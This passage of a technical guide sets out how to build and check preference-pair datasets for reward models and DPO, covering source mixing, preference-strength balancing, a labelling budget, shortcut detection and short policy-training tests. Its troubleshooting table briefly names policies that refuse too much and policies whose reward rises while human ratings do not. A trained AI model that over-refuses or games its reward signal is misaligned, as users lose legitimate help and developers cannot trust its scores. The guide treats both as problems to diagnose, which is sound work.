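Response length did not explain the pattern. Each category contains only some of the test's 805 prompts, so the two smaller differences could be noise. But the pattern is plausible. In mathematics, the policy mostly needs to stop making its own mistakes, which on-policy pairs contain. In creative writing, other models can supply good ideas that the policy would rarely produce.

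They then took half of the pairs from each source and kept the total number fixed. They repeated the experiment with a second starting model, from the Tülu 3 project, and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. These are the length-corrected win rates:

| Training pairs | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Llama, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% |
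| Off-policy | 14.2% | 27.9% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| On-policy | 15.2% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% | 21.1% | 29.1% |

The even mix did best in all four columns, and other proportions did worse for both models on UltraFeedback. The even mix also beat a more complicated method, closely related to PILAF, by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

The mix may have helped partly because its responses were better, not only because they were more varied. Their mean reward was −3.4, compared with −9.4 for the Llama model's own samples at a temperature of 1. The filtering experiments support this explanation. Li and Khashabi tried keeping the off-policy pairs with the highest total reward, the widest reward gap, the least similar responses or the highest probability under the policy. Selecting by total reward worked best in nearly every case. Mixing the top 40% with an equal number of on-policy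 pairs improved the results further.

Better responses may help a separate reward model less than they help DPO, but there is some direct evidence that reward models benefit from mixed data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They trained reward models on two public preference datasets, separately and together. One dataset was better for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and the other was better for factual accuracy. Training on both gave the highest average score with every base model they tried. The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their responses, so the result supports mixing in general but not any particular proportion.

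### Balancing pairs by strength of preference

A dataset can also have too many pairs of one difficulty. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, dealt with this when they built ToolRM, a model that judges how well an assistant calls software tools. ToolRM reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better one, so it does not produce separate scores. Its training data still consists of response pairs, which the researchers built like this:

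1. Five models respond to each request. A program compares each response with a reference and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A call with three of its four arguments right scores 0.75.
2. Requests where every response scores 1 go, because they contain nothing to compare. Requests where no response scores 1 go too, because the reference is probably wrong.
3. Any two responses with different scores make a pair. The difference is the strength of the preference.
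4. The pairs fall into groups according to their original dataset and their strength, in ten bands that are each 0.1 wide.
5. The final selection takes equal numbers from the groups as far as possible, starting with the most complex requests in each.

Suppose three groups hold 100, 1,000 and 5,000 pairs, and the developer wants 3,000. This method takes all of the first two groups and 1,900 pairs from the third. Random selection would take about 49, 492 and 2,459 pairs from the three groups.

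With 30,000 pairs, replacing the balanced selection with a random one lowered ToolRM's weighted accuracy from 71.9% to 67.2%. It also lowered the average complexity of the requests from 5.8 to 4.4, on a scale that counts tool calls and arguments, so the drop in accuracy could be due to the loss of balance, the simpler requests or both. Complexity seems to matter, because 40,000 pairs worked less well than 30,000, and the researchers attribute this to the simpler requests among the additional pairs.

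A program labelled these pairs, so even the closest ones had reliable labels. A developer who uses human labellers should make the closest band smaller, or pay for several labels on each pair in it.

### A plan for 20,000 labels

The following plan is a starting point for testing. No experiment has compared the shares in it with others. A label is one verdict by a person or a trusted model on one pair.

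The developer first sets aside 3,000 labels for a test set of 1,000 pairs, with three labels each. The test set should contain 250 pairs of each kind, whatever their share of the training data. That leaves 17,000 training pairs:

| Kind of pair | Mixed use | Safety | Reasoning | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the current policy | 45% (7,650) | 30% | 55% | 35% |
| Current policy and an earlier version | 15% (2,550) | 15% | 10% | 15% |
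| At least one response from another model | 25% (4,250) | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| An edited or deliberately poor response | 15% (2,550) | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Pairs from the current policy get the largest share because the reward model will score that policy's responses, and the reward model's accuracy can fall within weeks as the policy changes. About 5,100 of these pairs could each consist of the best and worst of eight samples, and the other 2,550 could be random pairs.

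Pairs with earlier versions link the scores of old and new responses and preserve some clumsier writing. A small share is enough for both.

Responses from other models should include some that are better than any the policy currently produces. Pan and colleagues prove that an idealized version of DPO does not change the probability of an excellent response that never appears in the data, though real networks generalize between similar responses.

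Edited responses cover mistakes that sampling rarely produces. Someone has to confirm that each edit made the response better or worse as intended, which uses up labels. Half of the edits should improve a response and half should damage one, so that the editor's style does not predict the label.

The shares change with the task for these reasons:

- **Safety:** A well-behaved policy seldom writes anything dangerous, so the developer has to produce more of the bad responses on purpose. Many of them should be flawed but not dangerous, since the generator's mix of quality affects which responses the reward model can separate. Some pairs should also compare an acceptable refusal with an excellent one.
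- **Reasoning:** On-policy pairs did best on mathematics and code in Li and Khashabi's experiments. If a program can check the answers, these pairs cost no labels at all, and the developer can spend the budget on qualities that the program can't check, such as clarity.
- **General chat:** Off-policy pairs did slightly better on open-ended prompts. It is also harder to damage a poem or a recommendation in a way that everyone would agree makes it worse.

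Spending the budget in stages is safer. The developer can label 4,000 pairs in these proportions, run the checks below, and then adjust the proportions for the rest. After all the pairs are labeled, the developer can train four more reward models, each with 2,500 pairs of a different kind removed, and test them on the current policy's pairs. The kind whose removal lowers accuracy the most should get more of the next budget. A difference of two or three points on 250 test pairs means little, so only a large drop should change the plan.

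The number of passes through the data is also worth testing. Wang and colleagues got their best results from one pass, but Malik and colleagues trained eight of their eighteen best reward models with two.

### Predicting the label without judging quality

Before training, the developer first checks whether source, length or style alone can predict the label. If any of them predicts it well, a reward model can also do well by relying on that feature.

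For sources, the rule predicts that the model or version that usually wins will win again. The reward model doesn't see the names of the sources, but it can often work them out from the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify where a response came from:

| Sources to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat assistants from different companies | 97.1% | 20% |
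| The base and chat versions of one Qwen model | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen chat model | 59.8% | 25% |
| One model at five temperatures from 0 to 1 | 37.9% | 20% |

Pairs from different companies' models therefore carry the greatest risk. Varying the temperature is much less risky, at least up to 1, so combining two temperatures is less dangerous than the theoretical worst case suggests. Asking the models for short answers or plain text hardly helped, as the accuracy for four open models fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% and 91.4%, respectively.

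The simplest length rule always picks the longer response. The developer should also try always picking the shorter one. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that much longer responses were still more likely to be the rejected ones in a subset of data designed to be neutral in length.

*UNMASK* also searches for phrases that help predict which response was chosen. In mathematics, the odds that a response was the chosen one were 22.7 times as high if it contained "let me help you solve this step by step". As with "Great question!", if the two responses in a pair are independent, the phrase raises the ideal score by the logarithm of this ratio, about 3.1 points. When many phrases are tested, some will look predictive by chance, so the threshold has to allow for the number tested. In the part of the data about precise instructions, none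 of the 95 candidate phrases passed.

*Personalized RewardBench* describes two small classifiers that use only style. One uses the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". The other uses the number of words, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation and number of sentences. The classifiers identified the benchmark's chosen responses with 61% to 65% accuracy. Six existing reward models averaged between 60% and 68% on the same data, so 65% is not negligible, although the paper treats the result as evidence that style is not a usable shortcut.

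A good baseline doesn't prove that the reward model uses the shortcut, since better responses may really be longer or better organized. The developer can find out by measuring accuracy separately on the pairs that the baseline gets wrong. Suppose a style baseline is right on 65% of pairs, and two reward models are both right on 72% (the figures are invented):

| Reward model | Where the baseline is right | Where the baseline is wrong | All pairs |
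|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 39% | 72% |
| B | 78% | 61% | 72% |

Model A relies mostly on style and does worse than guessing when style favors the wrong response. Model B has learned something besides style, so it is the better choice even though the two have the same overall accuracy.

### Putting every source on both sides

If a source predicts the label too well, the next step is to change the pairs so that each source supplies both chosen and rejected responses. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) shows how much difference this can make, in an experiment that trained models to rate image quality. Each image came with text, such as a description of its source, which matched the image's quality rating in one condition and was unrelated to it in the other.

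Models trained with matching text gave slightly better ratings as long as the text stayed helpful. When the researchers reversed the source descriptions, the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings fell from 0.88 to −0.03. Training with unrelated text removed nearly all of this sensitivity. These models rate images, not responses, but training can likewise lead a reward model to use a cue that predicts its labels.

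One-sided data are risky for DPO too. Pan and colleagues show that if β is 1 and every rejected response comes from the starting model, the ideal policy simply copies the source of the chosen responses.

As a rule of thumb, if a source wins more than 70% or fewer than 30% of its pairs against other sources, the developer should pair it with different sources before labelling rather than discard labels afterwards.

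### Accuracy by source and by closeness

After training, the developer measures accuracy on each kind of test pair, and separately on clear and close pairs, using the annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen response was. The results might look like this (invented figures, with equal numbers of pairs in each cell):

| Test pairs | Clear | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 74% | 55% |
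| Earlier versions | 88% | 58% |
| Other models | 93% | 71% |
| Edited responses | 97% | 90% |

The average accuracy is 78%, but this reward model is least accurate on pairs from the policy it is supposed to train. Before buying more close pairs from that policy, the developer should look at the three labels on each test pair. If annotators disagree with each other about most pairs, 55% may be near the best possible result. If they agree, the reward model has failed to learn a difference that people can see.

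With 125 pairs in each cell, the margin of error is about 8 points, so small differences between cells are unreliable.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how a reward model scores equally good responses. Malik and colleagues test this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it scores "red" far above "green", the policy will learn to say "red" even though both are correct. A developer can write a few dozen prompts like this.

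### Paraphrasing both responses

The next check is to have another model reword both responses in every test pair without changing their meaning, then measure accuracy again. In *Personalized RewardBench*, rewording lowered a standard score of vocabulary overlap between the two responses in a pair from 0.40 to 0.34. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3 points for roughly 1,000 pairs.

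Rewording can change individual rankings without changing average accuracy. If it turns 10% of the pairs from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the average stays the same although a fifth of the rankings have reversed. The developer should count those reversals and read some of the reworded responses in case the paraphrase introduced a mistake, which happens easily in mathematics and code.

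A reward model that passes the test does not depend on exact wording, but it may still depend on broader habits of the model that wrote the responses. When Sun and colleagues had another model rephrase or translate the responses, their classifiers still identified the original source more than 90% of the time. The checks on sources are therefore still necessary.

### Human judgment on fresh responses

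All the test pairs so far come from the same collection as the training data. For this check, the developer samples 16 responses from the current policy for each of about 300 new prompts and selects the one the reward model scores highest. People then compare that response with one of the other 15, chosen at random, without knowing which is which.

A useless reward model would win about 50% of these comparisons. The standard error is about 3 points, so a result below 56% is weak evidence of any benefit. The cases where people clearly preferred the random response are also worth reading. If the responses the reward model scored higher are unusually long or full of emojis, the pairs probably contain a shortcut that the earlier checks missed.

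This check is particularly suited to best-of-*n* sampling, and benchmarks also predict how well a reward model will perform in that use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

### A short policy training

Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 policy, which initially scored 54.1, with 17 different reward models. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same kind of data.

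Some reward models with high benchmark scores did far worse than this. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy, such as Llama's own chat model instead of Tülu. It also dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in policy training. The first mismatch did more harm, and changing the strength of the drift penalty did not fix it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with the recipe of a high-scoring one, rather than use the finished model as it is.

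Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) contains the same warning. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judge models that scored similarly on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

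A more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a reward model with 20 billion parameters was 66% accurate, and one with 1.8 billion was 54% accurate. Reinforcement learning with the larger model lowered the policy's average rating from 0.14 to 0.08, while training with the smaller one raised it to 0.33. This is an extreme case because the policy was tiny and the training had no drift penalty.

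One explanation, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors hardly affect the policy's training and a few help it. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predicted the final policy's quality better than accuracy did, though the correlation was still weak in some cases.

The last check is to train a policy for a few hundred steps with the prompts and settings planned for the full run. The developer saves a snapshot every 50 to 100 steps and has people, or a judge not used for the labelling, compare each one with the starting policy. Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, so a second run is worthwhile before rejecting a reward model.

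Testing several abilities is important because training can improve one and worsen another. After Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with their reward model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey exact instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. They attribute the drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict constraints. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's dataset often made the policy's training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that dataset.

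Response length also needs checking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes adjusting the reward for length and giving a conciseness bonus only to responses that are good enough. This can stop responses from getting longer, but if the pairs favour longer responses for no good reason, it is better to correct the pairs as well.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause in the pairs | Remedy |
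|---|---|---|
| Source names predict labels almost as well as the reward model | Strong sources mostly face weak ones | Match sources of similar strength and add pairs from a single source |
| Accuracy is below 50% where the length or style baseline is wrong | One length or style dominates the chosen responses | Add pairs in which the longer or more polished response is worse |
| Clear pairs are easy, but close pairs are near chance | Too many extreme pairs, or unreliable labels | Check agreement, then add close pairs with several labels each |
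| Edited pairs are easy, but the current policy's pairs are not | Too few ordinary or recent responses | Label new samples from the current policy |
| Rewording reverses many rankings | Traces of an instruction or of the editor's wording | Remove the traces and put edited text on both sides |
| The policy refuses too much | Safety pairs only compare bad responses with acceptable ones | Add excellent refusals, and harmless prompts where helping is better |
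| Scores rise in policy training, but human ratings do not | No pairs resemble the new high-scoring responses | Label those responses, retrain the reward model and restart the policy |
| Benchmark scores are high, but policy training fails early | The pairs use different prompts, or the reward model has a different base model | Collect pairs on the planned prompts and retrain from the policy's base model |
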